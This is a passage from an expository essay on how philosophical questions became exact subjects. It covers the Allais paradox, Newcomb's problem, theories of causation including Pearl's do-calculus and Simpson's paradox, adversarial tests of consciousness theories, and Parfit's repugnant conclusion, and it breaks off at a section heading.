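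The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory separates these two reasons. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, but a cautious person gives an improvement less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability. If $5 million is twice as good to this person as $1 million, A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she prefers A. C scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and D scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so she prefers D. These preferences match the popular answers to Allais's problem. Buchak proved a representation theorem for this theory too, from weaker axioms, so having such a theorem no longer distinguishes expected utility from its rival.

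Others keep the axiom and redescribe the outcomes. They suggest that getting nothing from B is worse than getting nothing from D, because someone who chose B gave up a certain million and will regret it. If so, the popular answers don't violate independence. But one can reconcile almost any pattern of choices with the axioms by describing the outcomes finely enough, and then the axioms would no longer rule anything out.

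I think Savage's argument about the tickets is strong, but it assumes that a plan should be judged by what remains possible partway through, which is close to what Allais denied. The theorem shows only that the popular answers and the axioms are incompatible, so people still have to decide which to give up.

Many economists responded by separating the question of how people choose from the question of how they should choose. Experiments can reveal how people choose, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built theories that fit the results better than expected utility theory does. The second question is still in dispute.

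### Newcomb's problem

Allais disagreed with Savage about an axiom. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which two people can agree that they should maximise expected utility and still disagree about what to do.

A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, or both. Yesterday a predictor with a good record studied you and guessed your choice. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if the guess was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the guess was that you would take both. You know all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

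| Your choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. If you treat your choice as evidence about the prediction, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). Taking one box therefore has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

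But your choice has no effect on what is in the box. Let q be your probability that the million is already there. Taking one box then gives you $1,000,000 × q on average, and taking both gives you $1,000 more, whatever q is. On this calculation, taking both is better however accurate the predictor is.

Philosophers call these two methods of calculation evidential and causal decision theory. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the distinction in 1978, developing a suggestion Robert Stalnaker had made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains why we can't always follow the rule of choosing the option that is better in every column. A student might argue that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she shouldn't study. She ignores that studying makes her more likely to pass. The rule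 works only if the choice makes no difference to which column is true, and the two theories differ on whether "makes a difference" means causing something or being evidence of it.

The theorems of the 1940s and 1950s don't settle this. In 1999 James Joyce proved a very general theorem that supports either theory, depending on how one interprets the probability of an outcome given an act. Each side can have axioms that suit it, so the axioms are not the main problem here.

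### The case for each choice

The best argument for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so end up richer. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both boxes leave with $11,000. A theory of rational choice that recommends taking both therefore needs some defence.

Causal decision theorists reply that the two groups didn't face the same boxes. Whether the opaque box held $1 million or nothing, people who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than people in the same situation who took only the opaque one. A friend who could see inside it and wanted you to have as much money as possible would advise you to take both, whatever she saw. On their view, the predictor rewards people for being disposed to do something irrational, but the reward is already either there or not by the time you choose. A causal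 theorist can agree that you would have been wise to turn yourself into a one-boxer before the predictor examined you.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the money evidential theorists win does not vindicate their theory, because this success doesn't generalise. If both boxes are transparent, most evidential theorists also take both, since they can see what is inside and their choice tells them nothing new. A good predictor will expect this and leave out the million, so they end up poor too.

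Causal theory also seems right about more ordinary cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung disease and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence of disease, but quitting would protect nobody. Evidential theory still appears to recommend quitting, to avoid that evidence. Its defenders answer that a smoker who notices her own craving already has the evidence, so smoking adds none. That answer works if she knows her own desires well enough, but people often don't.

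Yet causal theory has problems of its own. In another story, Death will come for a man tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and has already predicted which city he will choose. Whichever city the man leans towards, he has reason to think Death will be there, and so reason to prefer the other. Even people who agree on taking both boxes disagree about why. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument for taking both boxes, and defend the same choice with a different argument.

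### Where philosophers stand

In a 2020 survey, PhilPapers asked 1,785 philosophers about Newcomb's problem. According to its *Survey Results*, 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it. Of the remaining 1,071, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking one, and about 30 per cent gave some other answer.

Specialists are less evenly divided. The LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among 48 decision theorists, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent one, and calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". The group is small and its majority is hard to interpret. Specialists may be more likely to be right because they have studied the arguments most, but people who find causal reasoning persuasive may also be more likely to enter the field.

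Some people reject both evidential and causal decision theory. Supporters of a third approach wrote Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*. They think, roughly, that you should choose as if you were deciding what your way of reasoning produces everywhere it is used, including in an accurate predictor's model of you, and they take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on learning systems, also argues that both theories fail to capture the causal structure of the case.

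Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames 57 years without a consensus on Newcomb's problem on people's failure to picture the case concretely. Nozick thought everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time, but Neal expects many people would still take one. The evidential calculation favours one box even at 51 per cent, by $510,000 to $491,000. A predictor could plausibly be that accurate without special technology, by sorting people into categories and recording what each category usually chooses.

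However, the two theories conflict only if participants know nothing that lets them guess the prediction independently of their choice. Neal discusses a published story in which a predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that her classmates nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and under both theories she should take both boxes.

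Neal argues that taking both boxes is right in realistic cases, but not if the predictor is nearly perfect. He thinks a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating your thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, you couldn't tell whether you were the real participant or the simulated one. If you were the simulated one, your choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so you should take one box even according to causal theory.

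This result is useful for anyone who thinks the problem is pure fantasy. I doubt it will end the dispute, because an evidential theorist can accept every detail of the realistic cases and still point to the $900,000. Voting raises a similar question without any predictor. One vote almost never decides a large election, but your staying home is some evidence that thousands of people who think like you are staying home too. People disagree about whether this is a reason to vote.

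### How a field works without an answer

Most users of expected utility never have to settle these disputes. Evidential and causal decision theory differ over which act is rational only when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. An investor buying a few shares, or a doctor choosing between treatments whose effects she knows from good trials, can usually do the same calculation on either view. Economists have built much of the theory of insurance, finance and games on expected utility. People can therefore use an exact theory every day while its founding question, what it is rational to do, stays open.

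Logicians accepted Turing's definition quickly because they agreed about what a clerk with pencil and paper can do. Savage and Allais had no such agreement about which preferences are reasonable. Both knew that most people prefer the certain million, and Savage had felt the attraction himself, but he considered the preference an error, while Allais treated it as evidence. Nobody has found an independent test of whether a preference is reasonable. Williamson could fairly reply that physicists also have to decide whether a strange reading refutes a theory or comes from a faulty instrument, but they can often build a better instrument and measure again.

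## Causation: a recent departure in which philosophers took part

In their dispute, evidential and causal decision theorists assume that people can distinguish causing something from being evidence of it, but philosophers have found the difference surprisingly hard to explain.

David Hume noticed that when one billiard ball hits another, we see the second ball move, but we don't see anything that forces it to move. In 1748 he therefore proposed that one object causes another if every object like the first is followed by one like the second.

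The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* collects the standard counterexamples. Smoking causes lung cancer, though many smokers never get it. Hexed salt always dissolves in water, but not because of the hex. A falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Hume then restated his definition "in other words", saying that if the first object had not existed, the second would not have existed either. This is a different definition. David Lewis began his 1973 paper *Causation* by noting that Hume had "defined causation twice over", and he developed the second version. On his account, event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A, and a cause is connected to its effect by a chain of such dependences. To judge whether B would have happened without A, we consider the possible situations without A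 that are most like the actual one.

The barometer is a problem for this account too. It seems that if the mercury had not fallen, the pressure would have stayed high and there would have been no storm. Lewis ruled out this kind of backward reasoning. In his view, we should keep the past as it was and imagine that a small miracle stops the mercury from falling, in which case the storm still arrives.

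### Causes that raise probabilities

Other philosophers tried to define causes in terms of probability, starting from the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely. The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach did so in a book published in 1956, after his death, and Patrick Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in 1970.

Suppose that air pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, and that storms follow on 10 of those days and on no others. The barometer falls on 18 of the 20 days and sticks on the other two, one of which is stormy. A storm therefore follows on 9 of the 18 days when the barometer falls, but on only 1 of the other 82. The falling barometer makes a storm far more likely but does not cause it. Reichenbach's solution was to look only at the days with low pressure. Half of those days are stormy whether or not the barometer falls, so the pressure "screens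 off" the barometer from the storm. On his definition, an event causes a later one if it makes the later one more likely and nothing earlier or simultaneous screens them off from each other.

Common causes can also hide a real cause, as Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms pointed out around 1980. Suppose country people smoke much more than city people, and city air is a stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. Smokers might then get less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places.

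Cartwright's remedy was to compare people who are alike in all the other causes of lung cancer. The comparison must not hold fixed anything that smoking itself causes, such as tar in the lungs, because doing so could hide smoking's effect. Applying her definition therefore requires knowing a good deal about what causes what. Her remedy gave up Reichenbach's hope of defining causation without mentioning causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programme also produced no new methods for detecting causes, and other approaches have largely replaced it.

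### Drawing the arrows first

One of those approaches had been available since 1921, when the American geneticist Sewall Wright published his path diagrams. He drew an arrow from each cause to its effect and gave the arrow a number for its strength. Roughly, one could then predict how closely two quantities would vary together by multiplying the numbers along each path between them and adding the results. The researcher had to know something about the causes already to draw the diagram, since Wright did not claim that correlations could supply it.

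Nobody developed a general theory of such diagrams for some seventy years, and philosophers did a large share of the work when it came. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, all in Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department, published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, published his main rules in 1995 and his book *Causality* in 2000.

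A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that one variable influences another directly, without going through any other variable in the graph, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The main assumption connecting the graph with data is the Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it from within the graph. In the barometer graph, arrows run from pressure to the barometer and from pressure to the storm, so the Markov condition implies that pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

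Reichenbach's idea survived, but it is now used differently. He wanted to define causes in terms of probabilities. In the new theory, one starts from given causal arrows and derives which probabilities they allow. Giving up the definition made the problem tractable, much as ignoring the rounds already played helped Pascal make progress on the interrupted game.

We can sometimes still reason from the data to the arrows. A car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. Flat batteries and empty tanks may be unrelated among all cars, but they are related among cars that won't start, because if the tank is full, the battery is probably flat. When two variables are unrelated until we take account of a third, that is a sign that both arrows point into the third. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches data for this pattern. It can't distinguish all graphs,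 because the pattern is the same whether X affects Z only through Y, Z affects X only through Y, or Y affects both.

The algorithm also assumes that influences never cancel exactly. A gene might produce a protein and also suppress a second gene that produces the same protein. If the two effects cancelled, the first gene and the protein would look unrelated. Cartwright thinks such cases are widespread. But Pearl proved in 1988 that if we know the order of the variables in time and there are no hidden common causes, the probabilities determine the whole graph under fairly weak further assumptions. That achieves much of what Reichenbach wanted, though without a definition of causation.

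Austin's phrase "joint labours" fits this case better than any of the others. The philosophers at Carnegie Mellon proved theorems and designed algorithms themselves, rather than handing over a vague question for someone else to make exact. Their work fits Williamson's description of theoretical science. Dai could answer that philosophers first spent decades looking for a definition, and that they had no method for telling when to stop.

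### Seeing and doing

In the example of the 100 days, the chance of a storm is 50 per cent when we see the barometer fall. If somebody forces the mercury down, the chance is 10 per cent, as it is on any day. Pearl writes the first as P(storm | fall) and the second as P(storm | do(fall)). To work out the effect of setting a variable, we delete every arrow that points into it and leave the rest of the graph alone, which is the graphical form of Lewis's small miracle.

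The distinction is easy to get slightly wrong. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) also explains it with a barometer, but says that the probability of rain should be zero after someone sets the reading to low. Changing the reading neither causes nor prevents rain, so the probability should stay the same.

The best-known medical example comes from Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*. They counted a treatment for kidney stones as successful if the stones had gone, or had shrunk to less than 2 mm, after three months. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B used only a small puncture. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) gives the results by size of stone:

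| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (open surgery) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B (small puncture) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B has the better record overall, but A has the better record for both small and large stones. This is because doctors mostly used A on large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described it around 1900, and the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel included an example in an exercise for logic students in 1934.

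A new patient wants to know which treatment would do more good. In the causal graph, stone size influences both the choice of treatment and the chance of success. If doctors gave everyone treatment A, stone size would no longer influence the treatment, so we delete that arrow. The patients receiving A would then have the same mixture of stones as all 700 patients, of whom 357 (51 per cent) had small stones and 343 (49 per cent) had large ones. The adjustment formula expresses this:

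P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is success and z is the size of the stone. The formula takes the success rate for each size, multiplies it by the share of all patients with stones of that size, and adds up the results:

- For A, 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833.
- For B, 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779.

So A would succeed in about 83 per cent of cases and B in about 78 per cent, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) reaches the same result. The raw figures come from the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z), so they weight each size by its share among the patients who got that treatment.

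Dividing the patients into groups can also give the wrong answer. *A causation coefficient* describes a case in which the patients are grouped by whether they had an infection after the operation, instead of by the size of their stones. If the treatment affects the risk of infection, and infection affects recovery, then infection is part of how the treatment works, and dividing the patients by infection would hide that part of the effect. The raw figures would then be the right ones, and B would be better. Since every number in the table is the same in both cases, the data alone can't show which treatment is better.

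The adjusted figures also depend on the graph being complete. If doctors avoided open surgery for frail patients, for example, 83 per cent would overstate how well A works. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, which removes the actual influences on treatment, not just the arrows that represent them in the graph.

### What the do-calculus settled

Often nobody has measured the common cause, so nobody can adjust for it. Suppose an unknown gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. We can still calculate the effect of smoking on cancer if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and if the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. First we calculate how much smoking increases tar, which the gene doesn't distort. Then we calculate how much tar increases cancer among people who smoke equally, which removes the gene's influence from the comparison.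 Combining the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer.

Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for finding such routes. Each has an exact condition that one can check on the graph. In rough terms they are:

1. We may ignore an observation if it tells us nothing further about the outcome.
2. We may treat doing something as if we had merely seen it, if the only remaining connection with the outcome is the effect of the action itself.
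3. We may ignore an action if it has no effect on the outcome.

A researcher applies these rules, along with ordinary probability theory, until every "do" is gone and only quantities she can estimate by observation remain. But if she fails, she may not know whether no such derivation exists or she has missed it. Mathematicians who failed to find a proof were in the same position before Turing.

Pearl conjectured that the rules were sufficient, meaning that they can produce a formula for an effect whenever the graph and the observed probabilities determine it. In 2006 Huang and Valtorta proved this in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently. An algorithm either finds the formula or shows that none exists. If none exists, two models with the same graph and the same observable probabilities give different values for the effect, so collecting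 more data of the same kind would be useless. Shpitser and Pearl extended the result in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) to effects within a particular group, such as patients over sixty.

These proofs settled which effects one can calculate from a given graph and complete observational data on its measured variables. They did not show how to find the right graph, and they don't cover every kind of data. Researchers often have to combine several studies that each measured only some of the variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) proved in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that Pearl's rules can be insufficient for such data. In their example with four measured variables, the probabilities for three pairs determine those for a fourth pair, but no sequence of the rules derives them. They also noticed that nobody had given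 a general definition of "complete" for the do-calculus, so they had to write one before they could prove it incomplete. The earlier results remain correct under their definition.

### What caused this particular event

The do-calculus deals with what would generally happen if people smoked or had surgery. Courts usually ask what caused one particular death or accident, which philosophers call a question of actual causation. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, which is close to Hume's second definition.

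*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives a standard counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, yet nearly everyone would say she broke the bottle.

In 2001 Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Pearl proposed a definition that uses equations to represent what depends on what. It counts Suzy's throw as a cause because the bottle's breaking would depend on her throw if Billy didn't throw. But if we may suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause. The definition therefore has to limit which changes we may suppose, and counterexamples led to repeated revisions of those limits:

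- *2005.* A prisoner will die if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl shoots. Ann loads the gun, Bob doesn't shoot, and Carl does. The 2001 definition made Ann's loading the gun a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if Bob had fired and Carl had not. Halpern and Pearl added a further condition to exclude this.
- *2008.* An assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The 2005 definition made the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added information about what normally happens, so that one can disregard unusual suppositions.
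- *2015.* Halpern allowed people to hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No actual fact that we could hold fixed makes the breaking depend on Billy's throw. The new rule also gives the expected answers about Ann and, with a qualification, the bodyguard, whose act is now only part of a cause.

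Even the 2015 version has trouble with the case of an assassin who adds poison only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so all three versions of the basic definition count the antidote as a cause of survival. That seems wrong, since the bodyguard only cancelled a danger he had brought about himself. Halpern again appeals to what is normal to handle the case.

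Traditional philosophers work in much the same way. Lewis recalled in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that he had defended a counterfactual analysis in the second paper of his first philosophy course and had worked on it, off and on, ever since. Tim Maudlin noted that Lewis had urged people to abandon regularity accounts because they never overcame their counterexamples. Lewis's own programme had plenty of counterexamples too, and after more than 25 years Maudlin thought it was time to examine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that forty years of discussion have cast doubt on every simple counterfactual analysis.

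The equations do improve the procedure. Once people agree on a model, they can calculate what Halpern's definition implies, whereas they can argue indefinitely about which possible situations are most like the actual one. But somebody has to choose the model. If its only variables are whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws and whether the bottle breaks, Suzy's and Billy's throws play the same role. Halpern and Pearl added variables for whose rock hits the bottle, and Halpern explains that the model has to include our reason for thinking that Suzy is the cause. Adding variables in this way could rescue many definitions, just as redescribing the outcomes of a lottery can rescue the independence axiom.

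Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual causation is the right one, and that at most one can show that it is useful. Turing could start from shared beliefs about clerks, but people who define actual causation start from judgements about cases, and their definitions keep conflicting.

### Does the theory explain causation?

A more general objection is that causal graphs rely on the notion philosophers wanted to explain. An arrow means that one thing directly causes another, and to intervene is to cause a variable to have a certain value, so someone who didn't know what causation is would not learn it from the graph.

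Pearl accepts this, and has repeated Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". He thinks the theory is meant to make causal assumptions explicit and work out what follows from them. The alternatives have not done better at explaining causation. The Cambridge book *Metaphysics of Causation* examines six kinds of account, including those based on regularities, counterfactuals and interventions, and concludes that none gives a complete analysis of causation in other terms.

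The philosopher James Woodward, who defines causes by what would happen under interventions, replied in 2003 that his account is circular only in a harmless way. Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a new blood pressure drug. They have to know that the coin determines who gets the drug, and that it doesn't affect blood pressure in any other way. They don't have to know whether the drug works, which is what they are trying to find out. So people can use some causal knowledge to acquire more.

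This is a good answer to the charge that the account is useless, and doctors need nothing more to choose a treatment for kidney stones. But it doesn't help Hume's observer, who has seen the billiard balls move and doesn't yet know that anything causes anything.

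## Consciousness and ethics: questions that have not left

Infinity, computation, chance, rational choice and causation all became exact subjects, at least in part, when somebody found a definition or a set of axioms that other people could work with. These cases don't show that a question leaves philosophy once somebody states it precisely, because they exclude any question that people stated precisely and still couldn't settle. Researchers have worked hard on consciousness with experiments and on ethics with theorems, and they still disagree about both.

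### The question psychology left behind

In 1879 Wilhelm Wundt, a professor of philosophy at Leipzig, opened a laboratory for psychological experiments, and historians usually date psychology as a separate discipline from then. Wundt and his students measured, for example, how long people take to press a key after hearing a sound. Anyone with similar equipment could repeat the measurement, and psychologists later developed agreed methods for studying memory, attention and perception.

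These methods did not explain why brain activity comes with experience. When you touch a hot stove, nerves carry a signal to your spinal cord and brain, your hand jerks back, and you are more careful next time. Physiologists can trace most of these steps, but none of them seems to explain why touching the stove hurts. David Chalmers named this the "hard problem" of consciousness in 1995.

Scientists have wanted to take the problem over for more than a century. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, quote a 1902 article whose author hoped to convince readers that "the time has come to take up consciousness as a strictly biological problem". In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed the more modest goal of finding the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies a particular experience. In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that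 somebody would find them within 25 years. He conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links his concession to a large experiment that had just tested two leading theories against each other.

Such experiments are rare. Cleeremans and his co-authors cite one review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness and another that found only 7 per cent of experiments in the field tested more than one theory. Most researchers had looked for support for a theory they already favoured.

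### Testing two theories against each other

According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain is central to this broadcast. Giulio Tononi started instead from features of experience, such as its unity, and asked what kind of physical system could have them. According to his integrated information theory, the system must be a network whose parts influence one another so thoroughly that it does more as a whole than its parts would do separately. The degree to which it does so is called phi, which Tononi and his colleagues expect to be highest towards the back of the brain, where the visual areas are.

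The Cogitate Consortium brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers to agree on an experiment and write down beforehand which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letters. Each picture showed its subject from the front, the left or the right, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot a few particular pictures. Many of the others were irrelevant to this task, which helped the researchers separate seeing something from preparing to respond to it.

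The neutral teams used three methods because each has a different weakness. They scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows fairly precisely where the brain is active but not exactly when. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, which shows the timing of activity well but its location less certainly. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which show precisely when and where activity occurs but cover only parts of the brain.

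The theories disagreed on three points:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front as well |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back continues for as long as the picture does | The front responds briefly when the picture appears, and again when it disappears |
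| Which areas work in step? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas and the front, briefly |

On the first question, a computer program used data from the electrodes at the back of the brain to tell whether a patient was looking at a face or an object, and it was right more than 95 per cent of the time. With data from the front, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Both theories had predicted that this would be possible. Combining the data from front and back didn't improve the program's accuracy, which was also consistent with both theories. But the data from the front didn't show which way a face was turned, or which particular face or object it was, although the patients could see these things. Perhaps the front of the brain broadcasts only part of what we experience.

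The second question produced the worst result for workspace theory. A person's experience changes when a picture vanishes, so the theory predicts that the front of the brain will respond both when the picture appears and when it vanishes. Many electrodes there responded to the appearance, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 showed both responses. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was there. That was enough for integrated information theory to pass, although information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second.

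Integrated information theory did worst on the third question, since the visual areas did not stay synchronized. On the measure chosen in advance, neither theory's prediction came true. Using a different measure afterwards, the researchers did find brief links between the front of the brain and the visual areas, as workspace theory predicts. Integrated information theory's failure is a little less certain than it looks, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

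Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and wrote that "we invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves".

### Pseudoscience, or a clash of starting points?

Readers disagreed about the study. The New York Times (2025) reported that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "a tremendous piece of work". Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and thought it didn't test the theories meaningfully. In September 2023, while the paper was under review, he and others published an open letter with 124 signatories, calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment left the theory's fundamental claims untested, and critics also pointed out that on this theory even plants might be slightly conscious.

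Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, describing the dispute as a clash of two paradigms. Their theory starts from experience and works back to what could produce it, while most of their opponents start from what the brain computes. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field in the dispute.

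"Pseudoscience" is a strange word for a theory whose supporters agreed in advance to a test and then got a prediction wrong. But the signatories had a point about the test's limits. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about the location and timing of brain activity. Tononi could place consciousness in another part of the brain without giving up phi, and Dehaene could revise the role of the front of the brain and still keep the broadcast.

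Another obstacle is that rival theories often predict the same measurements, as Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Some supporters of a third view, on which we are conscious of a mental state when the brain represents that state to itself, also expect the front of the brain to hold information about what we see. The missing information about faces therefore counts against their version of the view too. Such a result can weaken several theories without helping anyone choose between them.

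Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, two neuroscientists in Ontario, would rather do without grand theories of consciousness, which they say are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively" (Highfield 2026, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*). Owen's best-known experiment did not depend on one. Twenty years ago, he and his team asked a woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home. Her brain responded just as healthy people's brains did, though most doctors would have assumed she was unaware of everything. Some later patients could answer yes-or-no questions this way.

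Owen's result convinced people because they already believed that a human who follows spoken instructions is conscious. Fewer would accept the same evidence from a computer. Cleeremans and his co-authors hope for a general test that would cover infants, animals and AI systems, but checking whether such a test works would require already knowing which of them are conscious.

Researchers are still refining the tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where it is easier to record from single nerve cells. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the Cogitate experiment, think the trouble may lie in the rarely questioned assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. They suggest giving it up in The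 Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026). If they are right, it may have been a mistake to look for brain activity that accounts for every moment a picture is on the screen.

Researchers therefore agree on using experiments to find out which brain activity accompanies what people report seeing, but not yet on using them to choose between theories of consciousness. Nobody has designed an experiment that would show why that activity comes with experience at all.

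### The repugnant conclusion

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Governments face such comparisons whenever a policy affects how many people will be born. Much of the subject, unlike the hard problem, is easy to state exactly. Suppose we use a number to describe how well a life goes. An excellent life gets 100, a life barely worth living gets 1, a life with nothing good or bad in it gets 0, and a life of misery gets a negative number.

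Compare a world of 1 million people, each with a wellbeing of 100, with a world of 1 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. Total wellbeing is 100 million in the first world and 1 billion in the second. If the world with the greater total is better, we should prefer the second, even though people there have little more to enjoy than potatoes and piped music. The same reasoning implies that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in 1984.

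It is natural to answer that we shouldn't add lives up. But Parfit found a way to reach much the same result without doing so. With numbers, a version of his argument goes like this:

1. Start with 1 million people at 100, and add another million at 20. The new people have lives worth living and take nothing from anyone, so the world has not become worse.
2. Now suppose everyone is at 65 instead. The average has risen from 60 to 65 and the inequality has gone, so the world has become better.
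3. It seems to follow that 2 million people at 65 are better than 1 million at 100. Repeat the two steps in the same proportions. After ten rounds there are about a billion people at roughly 1.3.

Each step looks harmless, so philosophers and economists have looked for a way of ranking populations that blocks the argument at some step. Arrhenius (2000) tested three of their proposals in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

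The economist Yew-Kwang Ng scored populations by multiplying average welfare by a number that grows more slowly as people are added. Suppose one person has a welfare of 100, the first person adds 1 to the multiplier, and each additional person adds 0.9 times as much as the one before. Adding two people at 1 makes the average 34 and the multiplier 2.71, for a score of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead makes the average 49.5 and the multiplier 1.9, for a score of about 94. Ng's formula therefore ranks creating one unhappy person above creating two people who are glad to be alive, a result Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion.

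Theodore Sider instead gave full weight to the best-off person and less to each person below. If each weight is half the one before, two people at 10 score 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 14 and one at 4 score 14 + 2 = 16. The formula ranks the unequal pair higher, though they are worse off on average. Problems like this led Sider not to endorse it.

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtracted a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding it up, so that a life improves the world only if it is more than barely worth living. If the amount is 10, then 100 people at 9 count as −100 and one person at −50 counts as −60, so by this count it would be better to create the one person in misery than the 100 whose lives are worth living.

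### What Arrhenius proved

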